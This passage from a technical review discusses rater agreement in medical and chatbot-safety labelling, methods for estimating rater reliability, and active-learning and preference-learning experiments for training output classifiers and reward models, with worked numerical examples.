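| Source | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Each physician against colleagues | 92.3%, κ = 0.81 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Mostly pairs of physicians | About 78%, κ ≈ 0.37 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two groups of physicians | Macro-F1 = 0.77 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Two experts | Weighted κ = 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three scales |
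| *DeepSurvey* | Panel of experts | Fleiss' κ = 0.66 |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Nine annotators | Mean correlation = 0.97 |

Weighted kappa penalises large differences on a scale more than small ones, and Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to a panel of raters. Macro-F1 averages a score for "met" and a score for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. In Zheng and colleagues' data, both groups marked slightly more than half the criteria as met, so macro-F1 should be close to plain percentage agreement.

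The first two rows describe similar work by similar people, but their kappas differ widely. Part of the gap arises because the evidence-traceable benchmark compared each physician with a reference built from two colleagues' labels, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. Such a reference contains fewer mistakes than one colleague's labels.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In the same benchmark, individual physicians' kappas were 0.64 to 0.81 on matching evidence but only 0.48 to 0.69 on applying it. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared rankings of doctors and AI systems in ten simulated consultations. Rank agreement was 0.915 for the total score on a case-specific checklist but poor for questions such as whether the doctor explained information clearly. In HealthBench, criteria with more evaluative wording had more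 disagreement. But the wording and the length of the text together explained only about 1% of the variation, so rewriting the criteria would probably not fix most of the disagreement.

High agreement percentages need the same caution here as in the two-physician example. Three experts who reviewed a language model's annotations for *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. They agreed with the model more often, 95.7% of the time, which suggests they were mostly confirming its existing annotations.

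Crowd workers seem to be a poor substitute for experts on subtle questions, although the clearest comparisons come from related tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts judging empathic communication had a median weighted kappa of 0.58. The experts' agreement with each other on a question was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the crowd's agreement with them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers repeated text-coding tasks from 14 research papers. Their agreement with the human coders averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, while language models averaged 0.33.

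### A hundred raters on the same conversation

With two or three raters per output, a developer can't tell a rater's mistake from a difference of opinion. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more raters per output. In the part with the most, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations.

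Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 usually gave a verdict, calling a conversation safe in just over 60% of ratings and unsafe in 33%. They were unsure in 6%.

A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. If a rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question 1% of the time, independently, 15% of safe conversations would be rated unsafe. A developer who combines many narrow questions into one label this way therefore needs each answer to be much more reliable than the final label has to be.

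The raters came from several ethnic and age groups in similar numbers, so their ratings also show differences between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A majority vote would block or pass the reply depending on whom the developer recruited, and more votes from the same group would only make the result look more certain.

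Homan and colleagues chose that single conversation as an illustration. They also fitted statistical models to the ratings of 252 people on 1,340 conversations, including a larger set with raters from India. Ethnicity and gender together had effects that neither had alone, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters from every ethnic group responded to how harmful a conversation was. Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to it, though only ten raters identified as Indigenous.

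DICES also has a safety label from Google's trust and safety experts for each of the 350 conversations. One expert gave the label, and a pool of five verified it. The crowd's majority vote contradicted the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

Random errors can't explain this disagreement. If each of 104 raters independently erred on 30% of conversations, the majority would be wrong on at most about one conversation in 4,000. The crowd and the experts must differ systematically. The crowd may have missed dangers that experts recognise, or the experts, who write the rating guidelines, may have applied a stricter standard than most people would. We can't tell which from the labels alone. Either way, a classifier trained on the crowd's majority would pass about 105 of these conversations that the experts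 would block.

### Where raters disagree

Raters disagree most often about borderline outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench split on 38.5% of cases when fewer than half the verdicts on an answer were favourable, and on 1.9% when more than 94% were. Part of this difference arises because the measure of an answer's quality includes the verdicts on the case itself, but a weaker pattern remained when they excluded that case.

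Zheng and colleagues similarly found that their two groups of physicians agreed least on answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, where about 28% of cases fell below a macro-F1 of 0.6. The share was 5% to 7% for the three chatbots with the highest agreement. The disputed answers were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. Different physicians graded different chatbots, so differences between the graders may explain some of the gap.

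An active learner might choose outputs like these. By the formula for D, a 38.5% split rate corresponds to an error rate of 26%, twice the average of 13%. The number of votes needed for a reliable majority is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², so each of these outputs would need about 2.4 times as many votes as an average one. A developer who measures noise on random outputs and then lets the learner choose which ones to label could therefore plan for too few votes.

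How far this applies depends on whether the cases the classifier is unsure about are also the ones physicians disagree on. They may not be, since the text embeddings in HealthBench didn't predict which cases would divide physicians. For example, a classifier can be unsure about an answer on an unfamiliar drug even when every physician finds that answer easy to judge.

Some disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves. HealthBench can't measure this because no physician judged a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A developer can check for this with little extra work by putting some old outputs back into a rater's queue.

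Preference pairs have the same problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements about pairs into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as an underspecified task or a difference in style. If the prompt doesn't say whether the user wants a short answer, one rater may prefer brevity and another detail, and neither has made a mistake. The usual preference-training methods treat such disagreements as noise.

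Raters may also share a bias, which can make agreement high even when their labels are wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness by the tone, confidence or crispness of a message. A chatbot can state a wrong dose as crisply as a right one, so raters who rely on these cues would accept the same wrong answer. UK AISI presents this as a research problem and doesn't measure how often it happens.

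Length could work in the same way. In HealthBench, physicians were not detectably more likely to disagree about longer answers. This could mean that length had no influence on them, or that they all favoured long answers equally. A developer could test which is true by showing raters a short and a padded version of the same answer and comparing the verdicts.

### Many outputs once, or fewer outputs several times

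With a budget of 1,000 labels, a developer can have 1,000 outputs judged once or 200 judged by five people each. Single labels give a more precise estimate of how often a chatbot's answers fail a criterion. At the rates of failure and physician disagreement in HealthBench, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 answers judged once and 2.1 points with 200 judged five times. This is because labeling new answers averages out differences between answers as well as between physicians, while extra votes on the same answers average out only the differences between physicians.

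*Don't Label Twice* proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers from noisy labels is to label more examples once each, rather than fewer examples several times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found similarly, using stored human ratings, that rankings of systems were more stable when raters judged n documents once each than when they judged half as many twice.

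*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, makes the best-known argument for more raters. It simulates comparing two models on N items with K ratings each. For every item, the simulator draws the shares of people who would give each answer, using a distribution fitted to a real dataset. It then draws the human ratings and model A's answers from those shares, and model B's answers from a distorted version of them. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the study examines how many ratings it takes to show this statistically.

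Pandita and colleagues tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance at one level of distortion and the K that worked best with it. "Accuracy" compares majority votes, and "total variation" compares the full spread of answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: K |
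|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 (tweets, 5 categories) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 (tweets, 12 categories) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In Google's summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. That holds for total variation. For majority-vote accuracy, which is closer to what an output classifier predicts, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets, and Korn and Welty recommend using more items.

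With K = 80 raters per item, a budget of 500 ratings covers only six DICES conversations. That may be enough to show that one simulated model is worse than another when the distortion can affect any item, but a sample that small would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a hundred. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected ratings because of the cost.

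Their simulator treats raters as interchangeable. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) models how each rater behaves across items, so a strict rater is strict on every item. With this change, the best number of ratings per item (K) for mean absolute error rises from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) also finds that five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics.

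All of these studies concern evaluation. For training, labelling each output once is better in theory when mistakes are random and unlabelled outputs are easy to get. In the usual bound for a passive learner, random label noise at rate η multiplies the number of outputs needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 20%. A majority vote of three physicians lowers the noise to 10.4% and the factor to 1.6, but each output then needs three labels, so the number of labels needed is multiplied by 4.8.

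Repeating questions matters more in active learning, because one wrong label can send a binary search to the wrong place. Repeated labels are also the only way to measure disagreement. A developer could collect one label for most outputs and several for a random subset to estimate the noise without tripling the cost.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct labels. It uses what Homan and colleagues describe as an expectation maximization algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates:

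1. Take the majority vote on each output as its provisional label.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate their error rates.
3. Use these rates to recompute the probability that each output is unacceptable, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

The full method estimates the prevalence of unacceptable outputs and two error rates per rater, one for acceptable outputs and one for unacceptable ones. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that half the answers are unacceptable and that each rater errs equally often on both kinds. Physicians A, B and C label 400 answers. All three agree on 201, A disagrees with the other two on 39, B on 71, and C on 89.

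If the majority is always right, A's error rate is 39/400, or 9.8%, B's is 17.8% and C's is 22.3%. Now take an answer on which A is alone. Either A is wrong and the others are right, or A is right and the others are both wrong. The two possibilities have weights

0.098 · 0.822 · 0.777 = 0.062 and 0.902 · 0.178 · 0.223 = 0.036,

so the probability that A is right is 0.036/(0.062 + 0.036), or about 36%. For the moment, the majority still wins. But B and C now take part of the blame for these 39 answers, so their estimated error rates rise and their votes count for less in the next round. By the fourth round, the probability that A is right has passed 50%. The estimates settle at error rates of 5% for A, 25% for B and 30% for C, and A is then right with a probability of 73%. The method overrules the majority on all 39 answers.

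A simple way to estimate each rater's error rate, η, is to compare how often pairs of raters agree. A and B agree on 72.5% of answers, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 60%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.45, 0.36 and 0.20. If errors are independent, each result is the product of the two raters' values of 1 − 2η. A's value is therefore √(0.45 · 0.36/0.20) = 0.9, which means an error rate of 5%. A has the lowest estimated error rate because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

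How much this improves on a majority vote depends on how much raters differ. Crowds can differ a lot, as the 19 rejected raters in DICES suggest. The physicians in HealthBench differed much less. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in labels to individual physicians, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Most HealthBench cases also had only two votes, so a developer would gain little from reweighting them.

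The method fails when raters share mistakes. Suppose A, B and C have the same error rates as before, but B and C trained together and make many of the same mistakes, so they agree on 80% of answers instead of 60%. The formula then gives error rates of 24% for A, 7% for B and 15% for C, so A looks like the worst physician despite being the most reliable. The method would also give a low score to an expert who correctly disagreed with a mistake shared by a crowd.

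## Experiments that replay stored labels

The theorems leave out constants and mostly describe the worst case, so they don't show how many labels active learning saves on real data. Researchers usually measure that by replaying stored labels. They hide the labels in a dataset that is already labeled and reveal each one only when a selection method picks that example.

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with language models, divides the process into five steps: start with a few labels, choose outputs, label them, retrain, and stop when the budget runs out. In a replay, labelling an output means looking up its stored label. Suppose physicians labelled 10,000 medical answers last year. The experimenter sets aside 2,000 as a test set and hides the labels of the other 8,000. The learner reveals 100 labels at random, trains a classifier,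 scores the remaining 7,900 answers, reveals the labels of the 100 with the highest scores, and retrains. After each round, the experimenter measures the classifier's accuracy on the test set and plots it against the number of labels revealed. A second learner does the same but always picks at random.

A paper can report the gap between the curves as a gain in accuracy or a saving in labels. Suppose the random learner is 88.0% accurate after 1,000 labels and 88.5% accurate after 2,000, while the active learner reaches 88.5% after 1,000. The active learner is half a point more accurate with the same number of labels, or needs half as many labels for the same accuracy. When the random learner's curve is nearly flat, a tiny gain in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in labels, and luck in training can produce both.

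### Scores for choosing outputs

Selection methods differ in how they score the unlabelled outputs. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the current model gives to label y on output x, y₁ for the likeliest label and y₂ for the next likeliest. Uncertainty sampling has three common versions:

- Least confidence picks the output with the largest 1 − p(y₁ | x).
- Margin sampling picks the output with the smallest p(y₁ | x) − p(y₂ | x).
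- Maximum entropy picks the output with the largest H(p) = −Σ p(y | x) · log₂ p(y | x), measured in bits.

If the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", all three versions pick the output whose probability is closest to 50%. They can differ when the classifier also has to name the fault. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% to three possible faults in one output, and 40%, 30% and 30% to the same faults in another. Margin sampling picks the first output, and the other two pick the second.

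Committee disagreement uses several models trained on the same labels, for example from different random starts. If V(y) of the K models vote for label y, the vote entropy is

−Σ (V(y)/K) · log₂(V(y)/K).

The committee's disagreement is zero when its models are unanimous and largest when they split evenly. The committee is a small sample of the classifiers that fit the labels so far, so the examples its models disagree on approximate the disagreement region.

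BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, estimates how much information a label would give about which model is right. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, compute it from K models as

BALD(x) = H(average of the K predictions) − average of the K entropies.

If every model gives 50%, both terms are one bit and the score is zero, because the models all make the same prediction. If half the models give 100% and the other half give 0%, the score is one bit, and a correct label would show which half is right.

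Core-set selection ignores the predictions and tries to cover the pool. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that represents output x. The learner looks for the set S of n outputs that minimises

max over x in the pool of min over s in S of ‖f(x) − f(s)‖,

so that no output is far from a labelled one. Finding the best set is NP-hard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, use the standard shortcut, which repeatedly adds the output farthest from everything chosen so far. The largest remaining distance is then at most twice the best possible.

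BADGE combines uncertainty with coverage. For each output, it calculates how the last layer of the model would change if the model's own guess were the correct label. With two labels, this gradient is

g(x) = (p − ŷ) · f(x),

where p is the probability of "unacceptable" and ŷ is 1 if the model would reject the output and 0 if it would accept it. A confident guess gives a short vector, and the vector's direction depends on the content of the output. The learner starts with one vector, often the longest, and draws each further one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest vector already chosen. The batch therefore tends to contain outputs that are both uncertain and different from one another.

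### One round by hand

Suppose five answers are left in the pool and the budget allows two labels in this round. Three models estimate the probability that a physician would reject each answer. Two numbers describe each answer's content, and the answers labelled so far lie at (4, 2) and (−3, 0).

| Answer | Three models' estimates | Average | Votes to reject | BALD, bits | Content | Distance to nearest label |
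|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose at the top of the recommended range | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0 | (5, 0) | 2.2 |
| B: adult dose for a heavy 12-year-old | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 0.42 | (−3, 4) | 4.0 |
| C: the same advice as B, reworded | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 0.31 | (−3, 3) | 3.0 |
| D: a drug during pregnancy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 of 3 | 0 | (0, −5) | 5.8 |
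| E: routine advice about a cold | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 of 3 | 0 | (4, 1) | 1.0 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A and B, whose averages are closest to 50%. Vote entropy picks B and C, the only answers on which the models split. BALD also picks B and C. For B, the average estimate has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the three separate estimates have an average entropy of 0.55 bits, so its BALD score is the difference, 0.42 bits.

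Core-set selection picks D first because it is the farthest from any labelled answer. Once D is in the set, B is the farthest of the rest, so it comes next.

Here, BADGE uses the average estimate as the model's p. Answer A has the longest gradient, (0.52 − 1) · (5, 0) = (−2.4, 0), so BADGE picks it first. The squared distances from A's gradient are 15.5 for B, 13.5 for C, 5.8 for D and 7.9 for E, so there is a 68% chance that the second pick is B or C. If it is B and there is a third pick, C has less than a 4% chance of being chosen, because its gradient is almost the same as B's.

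The best choice depends on facts the learner doesn't have. If physicians do split 52 to 48 on A, uncertainty sampling uses half its labels on a near-tie. BALD avoids A but uses both labels on practically the same answer. If the advice on pregnancy is dangerous, only core-set selection is sure to reveal this in the current round, because all three models confidently accept the advice.

### Text classifiers

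The older experiments with classifiers gave mixed results. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) replayed labels for classifying texts and for tagging names in them. Active learning helped with some combinations of model and dataset but not others. Labels chosen for one type of model didn't reliably help another type more than randomly chosen ones did.

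In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) identified one cause of failure in active learning. They tested a wide range of selection methods on models that answer questions about images, and the methods failed to beat random choice across five models and four datasets. The methods kept selecting questions the models couldn't learn to answer, such as those that require reading text in the picture or knowing outside facts. Active learning worked better when the pool contained fewer of these questions. A classifier of medical answers could have the same problem if the physicians' verdicts depended on an X-ray that the classifier never receives. It would stay uncertain about those answers however many labels it got, and uncertainty sampling would keep choosing them.

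Tamkin and colleagues (2022) had better results with pretrained models, which have already learned from large amounts of unlabelled data. Their paper, *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, studied training data that fits both the intended rule and a shortcut. For example, if every rejected answer so far gave a child the wrong dose and was also short, a classifier might learn to reject short answers. Labelling a long answer with a wrong dose would show which rule was intended. With uncertainty sampling, pretrained models tended to pick such examples and needed up to five times fewer labels than with random choice. Models without pretraining did no better with uncertainty sampling than with random choice, or did worse.

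A more recent experiment, *LLM on a Budget* (2025), also supports active learning. In this test of knowledge distillation, small "student" models learned to reproduce labels from a large language model rather than a person. The selection method, a variant of uncertainty sampling called M-RARU, beat random choice for every student model on both datasets. On GNAD, a collection of German news articles, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached 75% accuracy with 2,200 labels chosen by M-RARU. With random choice it had not reached 75% at 6,150 labels, the most the dataset allowed, so M-RARU needed at least 64% fewer labels to reach this accuracy.

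The gain varied widely between student models. Decision trees cut the data with sharp boundaries, which makes it easy to see where they are uncertain. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, needed extra calibration to make their probabilities usable, which reduced the practical benefit. A developer who builds an output classifier from a language model should therefore not expect the saving seen with the random forest.

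Chou and Chou (2025), in *LAUD*, collected new labels from a person instead of replaying old ones. They work for CMoney, which wanted to sort 100,000 product names, mostly in Chinese. They trained one small language model to recognise coffee products and another to recognise tea. Each classifier started with 16 labels and got 16 more in each of nine rounds of uncertainty sampling, for a total of 160. The person then checked 200 of the products each finished classifier had flagged. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

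| Category | How the training labels were chosen | Flags that were correct | Products flagged | Estimated correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Baseline | 96.5% | 1,102 | 1,063 |
| Coffee | Uncertainty sampling | 98.0% | 4,249 | 4,164 |
| Tea | Baseline | 83.0% | 4,253 | 3,530 |
| Tea | Uncertainty sampling | 95.0% | 4,320 | 4,104 |

For coffee, the comparison is 7 wrong flags against 4 in samples of 200, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in coverage is larger, with the actively trained classifier finding about four times as many coffee products. For tea, the 12-point gain is too large to be sampling chance.

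But the baseline's labels came from products that the untrained model already confidently placed in the category, so they included few of the confusing cases that a random sample would. The experiment also had one rater and two categories, and the share of flags that were correct doesn't count the products a classifier misses. In a filter on medical answers, those misses would be answers that pass when they should have been flagged.

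Chou and Chou also ran the process with Gemini, Google's language model, instead of the person. The share of correct flags was slightly lower, at 95% for coffee and 93% for tea. The classifier trained on Gemini's labels flagged 8,434 tea products, almost twice as many as the one trained on the person's. Chou and Chou couldn't explain this difference, and it's hard to know which classifier was better without a count of all the tea products in the pool.

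### Preference pairs labelled by people

Among experiments on preference pairs, those that replay people's recorded choices between two texts come closest to human rating. According to Melo and colleagues, raters in such datasets typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

Gleave and Irving (2022) made the first attempt to use BALD on such data, in *Uncertainty estimation for language reward models*. They trained several copies of a language model as a committee and requested labels for the pairs with the highest BALD scores, but this did no better than choosing pairs at random. Melo and colleagues suggest that it failed because large language models estimate their own uncertainty poorly, and because BALD scores each pair separately although the learner requests labels in large batches. A batch can therefore fill up with near-copies, like answers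 B and C.

Melo and colleagues tested this explanation on a dataset of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a person's choice between them. Many pairs in their pool shared a post, because the pool came from 92,858 pairs on about 14,000 posts. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It picks the pair with the largest

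BALD(x) + β · e(x), where e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d.

Here D(x) is twice the distance from a post to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, n(x) is the number of chosen posts within that neighbourhood, d is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A post gets a high e(x) if it has few close neighbours and the learner has chosen few of them. The learner updates n(x) after every pick, so choosing one pair lowers the score of other pairs about the same post before the batch is complete. In almost all of BAL-PM's batches, no post appeared twice.

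On the Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well, while BALD again showed no advantage. On news articles, a type of text the learner hadn't trained on, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels, and BALD also beat random selection. For most tests, Melo and colleagues trained only small networks on the features of a fixed language model with 7 billion parameters. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit and BALD still didn't help, so a larger model alone didn't solve the problem of near-copies.

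These savings are for log-likelihood, which measures the accuracy of the predicted probabilities as well as whether the model picks the right winner. A developer who only needs the right winner could see a larger or smaller saving. Melo and colleagues point out that selecting for variety also has a risk, because nonsensical prompts may lie far from everything else, and the method would then select them preferentially. Karamcheti and colleagues found a similar problem with outliers.

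Zhao and Jun replayed Anthropic's dataset of human choices between helpful or harmless answers. The algorithm in their main theorem is complicated, so here they used a simpler one. For each pair it estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error, and requests the pair with the largest

margin of error − |estimated difference|.

Like the algorithm in the theorem, it prioritizes pairs whose winner is still in doubt, even if other pairs have a larger margin of error.

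In one experiment, researchers trained a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately with their selection method than with random selection or four other methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and later nearly caught up. D-optimal design, which spreads its questions over the features without using the answers, started well but then improved more slowly. Evidently, varied questions help when the model has few labels, and questions it is uncertain about help when it has more.

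Zhao and Jun then used the reward models, which were trained on human labels, to pick the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, rather than people, judged the picks. They generally rated the picks made with Zhao and Jun's method higher, although some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

### Preference pairs labelled by a model

Many experiments replace people with a simulated rater, a formula or another model that supplies the preferences. This lets researchers ask about answers that no person has seen. It also removes some of the difficulty, because a simulated rater follows a fixed rule that may be easier to learn than people's judgement.

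In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used both kinds of rater to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from choices between short video clips. They requested labels for the clips on which a committee of reward models disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule led to worse performance than random choice on some tasks.

Zhao and Jun's simulation shows how uncertainty sampling can fail in this way. They generated 100 pairs, 60 with a clear winner and 40 that were close, and asked about them up to 20,000 times. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close pairs, which differed from one another almost entirely in one feature. The answers therefore gave little information about the other features, and many pairs with a clear winner remained unsettled. Zhao and Jun's own method settled more pairs than random choice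 and the other methods.

Ji and colleagues tested a method called ADPO on a language model with 7 billion parameters. ADPO is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, ADPO calculates the difference between the rewards that the current model implies for the two answers. If the difference is below a threshold of 1.5, meaning that the model assigns the higher-reward answer less than an 82% chance of being preferred, ADPO requests the stored label. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

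Ji and colleagues say that humans provided the stored labels, but the 62,000 pairs appear to come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. They measured the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped partway | 35,700 | 58.60 |
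| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.59 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.80 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that ADPO beats DPO with about half the labels. But DPO had already scored 58.60 after 35,700 labels, and the remaining 26,300 added only 0.06 points. A developer could have used over 40% fewer labels by stopping DPO at that point, without any selection method.

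When ADPO skipped the confident pairs instead of giving them pseudo-labels, it used more labels than the stopped DPO run and scored slightly lower. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than the choice of questions. Results also varied widely across the benchmarks in the average: compared with full DPO, ADPO gained 3.6 points on truthfulness but lost 1.2 on mathematics and 1.3 on a broad knowledge test.

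Chen and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to use GPT as a rater. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each prompt, chose a small share of these for GPT to score, and trained an evaluator on the scores. The evaluator then labelled about nine times as many preference pairs for DPO. With about 1,700 queries, this method improved the model by over one percentage point on a knowledge test, compared with less than 0.1 when they trained on GPT's scores directly. Choosing the queries by core-set selection instead of at random added another 0.34 to 0.6 points on the same test. In this experiment, training an evaluator mattered more than choosing the queries well. The evaluator resembles an output classifier, so this result is more relevant here than ADPO's benchmark scores.

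*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model writes new answers as it trains. The selection method chose prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then filtered the answer pairs by the difference in their rewards. The paper suggests that random choice was hard to improve on because the model's new answers were already varied and the model had already learned a great deal in pretraining. The experiments covered only this one selection method, two datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

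This seems to conflict with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that pretraining makes active learning work better. However, they studied classifiers whose training data left the intended rule ambiguous, so labeling a few unusual examples could resolve the ambiguity. In online DPO, the labels adjust a model that can already write good answers, and almost any pair may move it in the desired direction. A developer of an output classifier could face either situation, depending on whether an unintended rule also fits the first labels.

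The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. They used Gemma models and updated both the reward model and the language model as the choices arrived. A network estimated how uncertain the rewards were, and the learner used these estimates to request informative comparisons.

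Asghari and colleagues' language model changes as it learns, so a fixed set of stored pairs can't cover all the answers it might write. Melo and colleagues note that this is why methods that generate their own questions usually rely on simulated preferences. The tenfold saving reflects more than question selection. It was measured against training on a fixed dataset, and Asghari and colleagues credit part of the gain to a small positive nudge in the training signal and part to exploration. The continual updates probably helped too.

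They also predict that one million labels used with their method would match a billion used in the ordinary way, a thousandfold reduction. This extrapolates to 50 times as many labels as they used with their own method and 5,000 times as many as they used for the comparison. Few output classifiers will ever have that many labels, so the tenfold result is more useful to a developer.

### What stored labels leave out

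Researchers can try many methods and settings in a replay without buying new labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace pointed out that a developer without stored labels would have to pay for all the labels each method requests. Ji and colleagues found ADPO's best threshold, 1.5, by trying four. The run with the highest threshold alone requested 43,000 labels, so a developer who repeated the search would need at least that many. Ordinary DPO had nearly finished improving at 35,700.

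Most experiments also leave validation labels out of the count. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training in each round. A 33% saving could have avoided at most about 31,000 labels, a third of their entire pool, so the validation set was larger than the saving. A developer could use a much smaller validation set, and would also need one when choosing items at random, but the saving in the whole project would still be less than 33%. Chen and colleagues set aside 300 scored answers to choose among versions of the evaluator, which is about 18% of a budget of 1,700.

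The first round is another problem, because every score except core-set selection needs a trained model. Replays usually start with a random batch. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are unacceptable, 16 random labels have an 85% chance of including none, in which case the classifier has no examples of what to reject. Chou and Chou avoided this by using their language model before any training. They had the person check the eight products it most confidently put in the category and the eight it most confidently left out. Only 18% of the products it placed under coffee belonged there, but even at that rate, eight guesses would include at least one coffee product about 80% of the time. Xia and colleagues describe a related approach, in which a language model labels or writes the first examples itself. With either approach, the first batch may not include faults that the starting model does not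 detect.

Labels chosen for one classifier may also be less useful for training the next. A developer might replace the underlying language model a year later and want to keep the old labels. If those labels cover the outputs the first classifier was most uncertain about, the new one could already handle those cases and be weak elsewhere. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested this kind of reuse, and their results give no reason to expect the saving in labels to carry over. A random sample doesn't depend on any model, so it stays useful for training when the model changes, and it can also be used to estimate how common unacceptable outputs are.

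A stored label can't change if the learner asks again. Zhao and Jun mention that each pair in their human data has one fixed choice, so a mistake in that choice is permanent. In their simulation, though, the learner could request an average of 200 fresh answers per pair. Replays therefore can't test the repeated voting that near-ties require unless the dataset contains many raters per output. They also tend to leave out hesitation, because a dataset with only a verdict for each output doesn't show which raters would have preferred to decline.

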